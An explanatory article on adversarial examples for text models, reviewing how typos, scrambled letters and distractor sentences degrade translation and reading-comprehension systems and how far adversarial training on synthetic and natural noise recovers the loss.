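# Adversarial examples for language models: synthetic noise, distracting text and adversarial training

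## What an adversarial example is when the input is text

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person still handles it correctly. When the input is text, the alteration, or perturbation, may be a typo, an added sentence or a paraphrase.

Some researchers build adversarial examples to imitate an attacker, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. Others use them to check how much a high test score shows about a model's ability. A model can score well by exploiting patterns that happen to hold across the test set, such as the right answer usually appearing near words from the question. A well-chosen perturbation breaks the pattern without making the task much harder for a human reader.

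The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on perturbed inputs paired with the outputs it should give. This sometimes makes the model more robust in general, but sometimes helps with little beyond the perturbation used in training. Telling these outcomes apart requires careful definitions and measures.

### The origin in image classification

The term comes from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output a wrong label of their choosing. Write x for the image as a list of pixel values, r for the change, f for the network and l for the wrong label. The search then looks for the r that solves

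$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l$$

with every pixel staying in its legal range. On every network they studied, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of photographs AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random damage did much less harm. Handwritten digits under so much random noise that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while the digits that the search had altered never did.

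Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied an explanation and a much faster recipe. A model's loss is a number measuring how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel changes. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

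$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. Each shift is small, but an image has many pixels and all the shifts move the output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, the digits were still readable, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them.

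Theorists are still working on adversarial examples for images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines them in much the same way, as natural-looking inputs that differ from real ones by a small crafted change.

### Why the recipe does not carry over

A pixel can be made a thousandth brighter, but words don't allow such small changes because there is no word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) explains that the distance measures used to limit changes to an image depend on continuous pixel values and have no meaning for a string of symbols.

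Language models convert words into numbers, so a gradient can be computed with respect to those numbers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried to use this gradient in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their movie-review classifier represented each word as a list of 128 numbers, called a word embedding. A slightly shifted embedding almost never matches a real word, so their algorithm compared the plus and minus signs of the change indicated by the gradient with those of the change each dictionary word would produce, and chose the word that matched best. Swapping about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 words made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews.

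That figure is less impressive than it sounds. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* objects that words with nearby embeddings may not have similar meanings, so the procedure can insert words unrelated to the review. A person might also give the new text a different label.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the word embeddings and did not convert the result back to words. This let them keep the mathematics used for images. But no user can type a perturbed embedding, so they presented the method as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not claim that it defends against an attacker.

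The other obstacle is preserving meaning. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda doesn't change what it shows, but changing even one word of a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning, as Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which looks similar but reports a different event.

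### Valid perturbations, over-sensitivity and over-stability

Small edits to text can change its meaning, so a text perturbation needs a check that the image studies could mostly skip. A perturbed input is valid if a human reader would still give the answer that the test assigns to it. For example, suppose the review "a truly dreadful film" has the label "negative". Misspelling the adjective as "dreadfull" keeps the input valid, but replacing it with "delightful" and keeping the label makes it invalid, because the scorer would mark the correct answer, "positive", as wrong. Invalid inputs exaggerate the damage from a perturbation in a test, and they give the model wrong answers in training.

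Models can fail in two opposite directions. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, built tests for both.

- **Over-sensitivity** means changing the output when the perturbation leaves the meaning unchanged. If "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", a dialogue system should carry on as before.
- **Over-stability** means keeping the output when the perturbation changes the meaning. If "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", a system that still promises to bring coffee has ignored the negation.

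A model that ignored all its input would be as over-stable as possible but never over-sensitive, so a test for one failure provides little evidence about the other.

Jia and Liang's perturbation is slightly awkward to classify. They add a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Suppose a paragraph has Tesla moving to Prague in 1880, the question asks where he moved that year, and the distractor has Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. The right answer is still Prague. A model that switches to Chicago looks over-sensitive, because its output should not have changed. Jia and Liang diagnose over-stability instead, because the model treats the sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. Their reading fits the mechanism better, because the error comes from missing a difference in meaning between the question and the added sentence.

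### Noise, and what a 2017 model took as input

Spelling errors come from two places. Synthetic noise consists of errors that a rule or a random process produces, such as swapping two letters. Natural noise consists of errors that people really made, which researchers collect from edit histories or learners' essays. How much harm an error does depends partly on the units in which a model takes in text, and models of 2017 used three kinds:

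- **Words:** every dictionary word has its own embedding, and all other strings, "dreadfull" included, share a single "unknown word" symbol.
- **Subwords:** an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding splits rarer words into frequent fragments, so a typo yields a different series of fragments.
- **Characters:** the model takes in individual letters, either as one long string or to compute an embedding for each word.

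### Measuring the damage

A model's clean score is its score on the unperturbed test set. The score is usually BLEU for translation and often F1 for question answering.

BLEU counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation also appear in a human translation of the same text, and deducts points if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

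F1 combines precision P, the share of the predicted answer's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the prediction, as 2PR/(P + R). If the prediction is "city of Prague" and the reference is "Prague", then P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.5. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the reading test that Jia and Liang perturbed, takes the highest F1 score among several reference answers for each question and averages these scores over all questions. *BOS Summary* (2026) still scores answers this way.

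Jia and Liang write a test item as a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. If v is the F1 score of model f on one item, ordinary accuracy over a test set D is the average

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),f\big)$$

They then define an adversary A as a function that takes an item, and optionally the model, and returns a perturbed item. Adversarial accuracy is

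$$\mathrm{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

The second formula uses the same test items and scoring rule as the first and adds only A. If A returned every item unchanged, the two scores would be equal, so the gap between them shows how much the perturbation lowers the score. The comparison is meaningful only if A returns valid items that stay close to the originals, and Jia and Liang require both.

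A white-box adversary uses the model's parameters and gradients, and a black-box adversary works without them. Some black-box adversaries run the model on several candidate perturbations and keep the most harmful one, while others never run the model.

Adversarial accuracy depends on both the model and the adversary, which matters when comparing published figures. For example, suppose a reader makes random, independent errors on 5% of items. If the reader gets five equally easy variants of each item and only the worst result counts, accuracy drops from 95% to about 77% (0.95 to the fifth power), though no variant is harder than the original. Adversarial accuracy can also overstate worst-case accuracy, since a better search might have found a more damaging input.

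### Two things that go by the name of adversarial training

In the image literature, adversarial training has a precise objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs x with their correct labels y. The inner maximisation finds, for each input, the allowed perturbation δ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on those worst cases. Training alternates between the two, finding new worst cases each time because the parameters keep changing. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner step by taking repeated small gradient steps and moving the result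 back into S whenever it falls outside. If the loss were small for every perturbation in S, none of them could fool the model. In practice, their best networks reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

Most early text studies did something simpler. They made a perturbed copy T(x) of each training input once, without consulting the model, and added the copies to the training data:

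$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L\big(\theta,T(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

Some dropped the first term and trained only on the perturbed copies. Neither version has an inner maximisation, so T produces a typical perturbation rather than the worst one, and the copies stay fixed while the model changes.

One reason was that the image procedure needs new adversarial examples at every training step, which is practical when one gradient calculation produces them. Jia and Liang judged it infeasible where only slower adversaries exist, and producing their own test sentences involved paid crowd workers. Another reason was that the set S can be every change below a fixed size for images, but for text it would have to be every valid rewording of a sentence, which nobody can list.

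Experiments on images suggest that training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random pixel noise, then tested them on fast-gradient-sign examples. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, about the same as with no defence. Training on adversarial examples regenerated during training reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise has no particular direction, so on average it barely changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training amounts to training on noisy examples.

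These experiments, however, tested against worst-case perturbations. Ordinary typing errors are an easier target, and training a translation system on random typos might be enough to handle them. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from ordinary data augmentation, which adds changes expected in the test set. By that standard, much of the early text work was augmentation, but the text literature still uses "adversarial training" for both.

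In 2018, Niu and Bansal cited four studies as precedents for training on perturbed inputs with the original correct outputs. Jia and Liang added distracting text to the paragraphs of a reading test. In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) put hesitations, restarts and self-corrections into restaurant-booking dialogues. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) misspelled the input to translation systems. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) rewrote sentences to fit a chosen grammatical form.

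### How much of the loss training wins back

These studies use different tasks and different scores, so a common yardstick helps. The share of loss recovered is the part of the score lost to a perturbation that adversarial training wins back:

$$\frac{\text{trained model's perturbed score}-\text{original model's perturbed score}}{\text{original model's clean score}-\text{original model's perturbed score}}$$

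Suppose a model scores 80 on clean text and 50 on text with typos, and after training on typos it scores 71 on the typo test. The share of the lost score that training recovered is (71 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 70%. Zero means the score on perturbed text didn't improve, and a negative value means it fell. The share can exceed 100% if the trained model does better on perturbed text than the original did on clean text. It becomes erratic when the perturbation barely lowered the original model's score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

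The formula also leaves out the trained model's clean score. If training had lowered that score from 80 to 72 in the example, it would look less worthwhile, even with a typo score of 71. For this reason, Niu and Bansal report results on both perturbed and original inputs after training.

Recovering a high share of the loss on typos doesn't show how well a model handles other changes to the text. Testing that requires a held-out perturbation, a kind of change left out of training. Suppose the same model scored 48 on paraphrased text before its training on typos and 51 afterwards. It recovered 3 of the 32 points lost to paraphrasing, or about 9%.

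## Misspelled input and machine translation

People type much of the text they want translated, so a translation system has to cope with misspellings. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, swapped neighbouring letters, scrambled words and replaced letters with random characters, and the translations became much worse. They warned that these errors were idealised and left real noisy text to future work. Later that year, Belinkov and Bisk compared synthetic with natural noise and measured whether training on one protects a system against the other.

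### Four synthetic noises

Belinkov and Bisk wrote four rules for damaging a word, which they illustrate on the word "noise":

| Name | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, but leave the first and last letters alone | nosie |
| Mid | Shuffle all the letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Rand | Shuffle all the letters | iones |
| Key | Replace one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

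Swap and Mid skip words of fewer than four letters, which have too few middle letters to rearrange. Rand and Key apply to every word, so a sentence with Key noise has a typo in each word, more than even a careless typist would make. All four rules keep the word's length the same. They are also black-box, since none uses the model's gradients to find the letter whose change would do the most harm.

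Mid noise comes from an internet meme claiming that people can read jumbled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) note that the meme has no specific scientific backing, although people can recognise scrambled common words to some extent. Belinkov and Bisk cite an experiment in which jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11%, but add that most such research used English.

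Swap therefore looks valid for most sentences, and Mid for many. Rand is more doubtful, because few readers would recognize "iones" as "noise" without context, and Rand scrambles the surrounding words too. Belinkov and Bisk call it extreme and include it for completeness. Many people may also struggle with Rand, so a low score on it is weaker evidence of a flaw in a system than a low score on Swap.

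### Errors that people made

For natural noise, the ideal test would pair sentences containing real errors with good translations. Belinkov and Bisk had no such collection, so they put real errors into clean sentences. They built a look-up table for each language, listing words alongside misspellings or wrong forms that people had written in their place:

- **French:** 65,156 words, from Wikipedia edit histories. Most of the errors were wrong accents, wrong homophones and wrong verb endings.
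- **German:** 1,344 words, from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners.
- **Czech:** 6,036 words, from essays by non-native speakers, with errors in capitals, consonants, inflections and much else.

Each listed word had between two and three errors on average. The program replaced every word in the text that appeared in the table with one of its listed errors, chosen at random with equal probability. This changed 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The German table was small but still changed this many words because it contained many common short ones. Among German words of more than four letters, the program changed only 25%.

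The errors in the French test text are real, but they are unrealistically frequent. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.18% of the English words in one collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. The share of words with errors in the French test text is nearly twenty times as large.

The substitution also ignores context. When a French writer picks the wrong homophone, the rest of the sentence usually makes the intended word clear. If the program puts wrong homophones and wrong verb endings into two words out of five, the reader has less context to work out the intended words. Some of these sentences may no longer be valid, and the human check that Belinkov and Bisk describe covers a scrambled sentence rather than these texts.

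### How far the translations fell

The test sentences came from TED talks in French, German and Czech, with English as the target language. The three systems differ in the units they use:

- **char2char** takes in single characters and produces single characters.
- **Nematus** uses subwords from byte-pair encoding.
- **charCNN** keeps whole words as units but computes each word's representation from its letters.

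The training experiments depend on the third system, which represents each letter as a list of 25 numbers. A filter slides along the word, computing a weighted sum of the numbers for six letters at a time, and the system keeps only the filter's highest value for that word. The system has 1,000 filters, so each word becomes a list of 1,000 values. A recurrent network then processes these lists in order, as it would ordinary word embeddings.

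Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves on TED talks and took the other two systems ready-made, for German and Czech only. The clean scores are therefore not a fair contest between designs, and the useful comparison is between each system's clean score and its own noisy ones. All figures are BLEU:

| Language | System | Clean | Natural | Key | Swap | Mid | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
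| French | charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German | Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |
| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 7.13 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 |
| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 2.88 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 |

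Natural errors lower the French system's score by 25 points, well over half. They do less harm than the synthetic noises in every row, but they also alter about half the words or fewer, while Key alters all of them. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that natural errors are easier to handle per altered word.

Nematus does worst on keyboard typos. An example from Heigold and colleagues suggests why subwords are fragile. Their subword vocabulary had a single unit for "used" but split the scrambled "uesd" into "u", "es" and "d". More surprisingly, the character-based systems collapse too, even though a typo leaves most of a word's letters in place and a system built on letters might have been expected to use them.

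Belinkov and Bisk also tried a German version of the meme, which begins "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstiät". A native speaker who didn't know the meme translated it without trouble, including the claim that "it doesn't matter which order letters in a word are". Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output unchanged. The char2char system produced a sentence about the important features of Cambridge and then repeated itself. The charCNN output mentioned Cambridge University, followed by "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

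An obvious fix is to correct the spelling before translating. Belinkov and Bisk tested this by running the texts with natural errors through Google Translate before and after accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for every mistake it found.

| Language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 18% |
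| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32% |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 | −8% |

For Czech, the spell-checker often offered a long list of inflected forms, and taking the first one did more harm than good. Always accepting the first suggestion is crude, so a better corrector might have recovered more. But some of these errors, such as wrong homophones, are hard for any checker that treats words one at a time, because each word is spelled correctly.

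### Averaging the letters

Another approach is to build a model that cannot register the order of the letters. Belinkov and Bisk call theirs meanChar. It represents a word w with letters c₁ to cₙ by the average of the letters' embeddings:

$$r(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i)$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "noise", "nosie", "nisoe" and "iones" all get exactly the same representation. Swap, Mid and Rand therefore have no effect at all, and the model's score on scrambled text equals its clean score by definition. A typo is different because it changes which letters are in the sum. Turning "noise" into "noide" shifts the average by

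$$\frac{e(d)-e(s)}{5}$$

A misspelling may shift a word's representation only slightly, but training on clean text does not teach the rest of the network to ignore that shift. A shift of the same size can separate two unrelated words, such as "house" and "mouse".

The scores fit this account. After training on clean text, the French meanChar model scored 34.26 on scrambled text, compared with between 1.71 and 10.52 for charCNN. It scored lower than charCNN on keyboard typos (4.27) and natural errors (12.58). The German model showed the same pattern, scoring 27.53 on scrambled text, 3.34 on keyboard typos and 9.41 on natural errors.

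Discarding letter order makes translation worse even when the input is spelled correctly. The English words "form" and "from", for example, would get the same representation. On clean text, meanChar scored about 8 BLEU points lower than charCNN in French and 7 lower in German, and it scored only 3.73 in Czech, which Belinkov and Bisk tentatively attribute to the language's complex word forms.

Training meanChar on noisy text gave erratic results. After training on Key noise, the French model scored 29.75 on Key, but the German model scored only 8.84. When trained on a mixture of Key and natural errors, the French model scored 24 or more on every noisy test, but it scored only about 3 when Rand was added to the mixture. Adding Rand should have made the task easier, since a scrambled sentence is identical to a clean one for this model. The low score looks more like the result of a failed training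 run than an effect of the noise.

### Training on misspelled text

The main experiment used charCNN. For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk trained a new model on a noisy copy of the training set, without any clean sentences. For mixtures, they picked one of the noises at random for each sentence. They then tested every model on clean text and on each noise separately. These are the French scores, with "none" for the original model:

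| Training noise | Clean | Swap | Mid | Rand | Key | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Mid | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
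| Rand + Key | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Rand + Natural | 36.86 | 38.95 | 38.44 | 38.63 | 6.67 | 33.89 |
| Key + Natural | 38.47 | 17.33 | 10.54 | 1.52 | 38.62 | 34.66 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one type of noise protects very well against that same type. It recovers all of the loss from Swap, 93% of the loss from Rand and 89% of the loss from Key.

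Training on one of the three scrambling noises can protect against the others, but mostly in one direction. A model trained on Rand handles Swap and Mid, which makes sense because Rand could produce any Swap or Mid shuffle. A model trained on Mid, which leaves the first and last letters in place, scores only 3.36 on Rand.

Training on scrambled words does not help with typos, and training on typos does not help with scrambled words. Training on Key leaves the Swap score unchanged at 10.56. Training on Rand lowers the Key score from 8.26 to 3.11, presumably because the model has learned to rely on the set of letters in a word and does worse when one of them is wrong.

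Training on synthetic noise barely helps with natural errors. A model trained on a mixture of Rand and Key, which together cover scrambling and typos, scores above 38 on all four synthetic tests. On natural errors, which it did not see in training, it scores 18.71, compared with 17.42 for the original model, and so recovers only 5% of the loss. The same mixture recovers 8% in German and makes the Czech score slightly worse.

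Training on natural errors recovers 74% of the French loss on natural errors, but the clean score falls from 42.54 to 28.77, by far the largest drop in the table. This is probably because the program replaces every occurrence of a word listed in the table of errors. These words make up 40% of the original text, so clean test sentences contain many correct spellings that almost never appeared in training.

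The mixture of Rand, Key and natural errors avoids the worst of this. It scores 31.77 on natural errors, recovering 57% of the loss, and its clean score drops by about 5.6 points to 36.97. Belinkov and Bisk favour this model because it has the best average over the six tests, at 35.70. But the average is a questionable guide because four of the six tests are synthetic. The Rand and Key mixture averages 35.51, nearly the same, yet it can barely handle natural errors. For French text with typos and human errors but no scrambled words, training on Key plus natural errors is the better choice, because it beats the three-noise mixture on clean text, Key and natural errors.

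The clean cost may also be partly avoidable. Heigold and colleagues started from a model trained on clean German–English data and continued training on a mixture in which half the sentences were still clean. The rest had swaps, scrambled words or random replacement characters. With characters as input units, the BLEU scores changed as follows:

| Test text | Before noise training | After | Share of loss recovered |
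|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.7 | 30.6 | – |
| Swaps, 5% chance at each letter | 25.0 | 29.2 | 74% |
| Replacements, 5% of letters | 21.7 | 27.1 | 60% |
| Scrambled, first and last letters fixed | 5.4 | 20.0 | 58% |

The clean score hardly changed. With subwords as input, training recovered less of the loss (44% on swaps), and the clean score fell by 1.2 points. These noises were lighter than most of those in the French table, so the clean sentences may not be the only reason the clean scores changed so little. Still, keeping some clean text in the training data is an easy precaution that the later study didn't take.

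The best natural-noise scores have another problem. The same look-up table supplied the errors for both the training and the test sentences, and Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge that some replacements occur in both. They checked whether this overlap made the test easier by lowering the share of test words missing from the training text, but with natural noise the share was about the same as with clean text. The similar share also implies that most of the misspellings in the test had already appeared in training. With two or three errors per listed word, the training text would have contained every wrong form of a common word many times.

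A score of 36.00 therefore shows that a model can learn a long list of misspellings, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can handle misspellings outside the list. The German results fit this worry, since the German table had only 1,344 words and training on natural errors recovered 99% of the loss. The Czech results fit it less well, since the Czech table was also much smaller than the French one, but training recovered 72% of the loss.

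### What the filters learned

The charCNN model can learn to handle scrambled words, which is a little odd given that its filters depend on letter order. Belinkov and Bisk point out that a filter can lose this dependence if its weights for the six positions become equal. It then adds up the letters in its window, much as meanChar does. They also speculate that in a model trained on mixed noise, different filters specialise in different kinds of noise.

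To investigate, they measured how unequal the weights were. Let w with subscripts k, j and d be the weight that filter k gives to the d-th of the 25 numbers for the letter at position j. For each d they took the variance over the six positions and averaged it over all the filters:

$$V_d=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\mathrm{Var}\big(w_{k,1,d},\ldots,w_{k,6,d}\big)$$

A low value means the filters treat the six positions nearly alike. The model trained on Rand had by far the lowest values in all three languages, so it had learned to work roughly like meanChar. Models trained on Key or on natural errors had high values, and the model trained on all three noises fell in between.

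This is good evidence about the Rand model, but it doesn't settle whether the filters specialise, because the formula averages over them. The average would be middling if half the filters ignored order and half depended on it, or if every filter depended on order to the same moderate degree. A histogram of the individual filters' variances could have distinguished these cases.

### Why synthetic noise missed the real errors

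Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German natural errors by hand to see what the synthetic noises lacked. They attributed 34% to the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", where "z" and "tz" sound the same. Another 32% were missing letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, inserted letters and swaps such as "Eltren" for "Eltern".

None of the four synthetic rules produces either of the two main types of misspelling. All four keep the length of a word fixed, so they cannot drop a letter, and Key replaces letters based on keyboard position, regardless of sound. Only the swaps, a minority of the sample, closely resemble anything in the synthetic training data.

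The percentages are rough because there were only 40 examples, so 34% is about 14 errors. Many of the German errors came from language learners, so phonetic errors may be more common here than in native speakers' typing. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that generating good synthetic errors would probably require explicit knowledge of sounds and grammar. However, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues later got good results on natural errors by training on a mixture of simple synthetic ones.

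### Newer translation models

Peters and Martins retested the long-accepted claim that neural translation breaks on misspelled input, using four systems. OPUS is a family of conventional models, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB is a translation model covering 202 languages, TowerInstruct is an open large language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older commercial model from OpenAI.

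They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in each test text and scored the output with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. They then fitted a straight line to the decline, whose slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word had an error. For French to English the results were:

| System | Clean score | Loss with a swap in every word | Loss with a keyboard typo in every word |
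|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 89.21 | 66.00 | 66.05 |
| NLLB | 89.25 | 20.75 | 21.80 |
| TowerInstruct | 89.63 | 27.64 | 31.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.45 | 5.85 | 8.63 |

The four models perform nearly the same on clean text, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The old finding still holds for the conventional models but mostly fails for GPT-3.5. None of the open models used a technique designed for robustness.

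Peters and Martins could not determine why some models handled misspellings better than others. Size and the number of languages do not seem to be enough to explain it, since M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size did not. Exposure to misspelled text in training is another possible explanation, but they could not check this for GPT-3.5, whose training data is secret.

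When at least half the words in an English text had synthetic errors, running a neural spelling corrector before translation into French could raise the score of OPUS by more than 40 points, but it slightly lowered the score of GPT-3.5. On real Reddit posts, correction lowered the scores of all four systems by a point or more, because the posts had few misspellings to fix and the correctors introduced errors of their own.

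GPT-4 can largely undo even Rand noise. Cao and colleagues gave it news sentences in which every word was fully scrambled and asked for the originals. Its answers removed 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the scrambled text into the original. The test did not include translation, but a model that can restore the sentence has the information it needs to translate it.

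Smaller models still have trouble when errors are dense. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on text with inserted errors from Wikipedia edit histories. Its translation score fell from 35.20 at an error rate of 10% of words to 28.12 at 40% and 22.47 at 70%. The 40% rate is close to that of the French and German tests from 2017. Some of the decline may not reflect a weakness in the model, because some replacements in the Wikipedia list change a word's meaning.

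Losses are smaller when fewer words are altered, at least outside translation. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes or accents from French questions or added keyboard typos. The higher of their two settings changed 5% to 10% of the words. Six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points of accuracy.

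## Choosing training noise that carries over to real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that training on synthetic noise does little for natural errors. In 2019 Karpukhin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same three languages and recovered as much as half of the performance lost to natural errors. Five years later Peters and Martins still called the question open because the published results contradict each other. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in the errors researchers added to the training data and the text they tested on.

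It matters whether training on synthetic noise carries over to real misspellings, because real ones are hard to collect. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that each new language needs its own engineering effort, and that mistakes vary between groups of people and over time. Synthetic noise, such as deleting a random letter, can be generated without collecting any real errors.

### A lighter mixture of errors

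Karpukhin and colleagues' program goes through each training sentence word by word. It leaves a word alone with 60% probability and applies each of four errors with 10% probability:

| Error | Rule | Result for "whale" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove a letter | whle |
| Insertion | Add a letter at a random position | wxhale |
| Substitution | Replace a letter with a random one | whalz |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters | wahle |

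The program draws new errors in every epoch, that is, every time training passes through the data. Over ten epochs the model sees a given word spelled correctly about six times and misspelled in various ways the other four. Hardly any sentence stays clean, since a ten-word sentence escapes all errors only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). If T is a random draw of errors, training minimises

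$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(\theta,T(x_i),y_i)\big]$$

Because the errors keep changing, the model can't memorise one fixed set of misspellings.

The natural errors appeared only in the tests and came from much the same sources as in the earlier study. Karpukhin and colleagues inserted them at three rates, the highest of which damaged every word that had a listed misspelling. The scores are BLEU:

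| Language | Words with errors | Clean training | Noisy training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | – |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | – |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
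| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | – |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −14% |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

At the highest German error rate, the errors lowered the score from 34.20 to 12.49, a drop of 21.71 points. Noisy training raised it to 23.34, recovering 10.85 points, or 50% of the loss. In the earlier study, the best German mixture without natural errors recovered 8%. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point in either direction.

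The gains are much smaller at low error rates. With errors in 2.4% of German words, noisy training raised the score by 0.22 points, but it lowered the score on clean text by 0.67. It would make little difference for a service whose users spell reasonably well. The Czech gains are small at every error rate, perhaps because the Czech errors come from learners' essays and often involve inflection, which random letter changes rarely imitate.

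### Missing and extra letters

Karpukhin and colleagues retrained the German system with one kind of noise at a time, and then with each kind left out of the mixture, to find out which errors were responsible for the improvement. They tested on text with the highest rate of natural errors, where the system trained on clean text scored 12.49 and the one trained on the full mixture scored 23.34.

| Noise | Trained on this noise alone | Trained on the other three |
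|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

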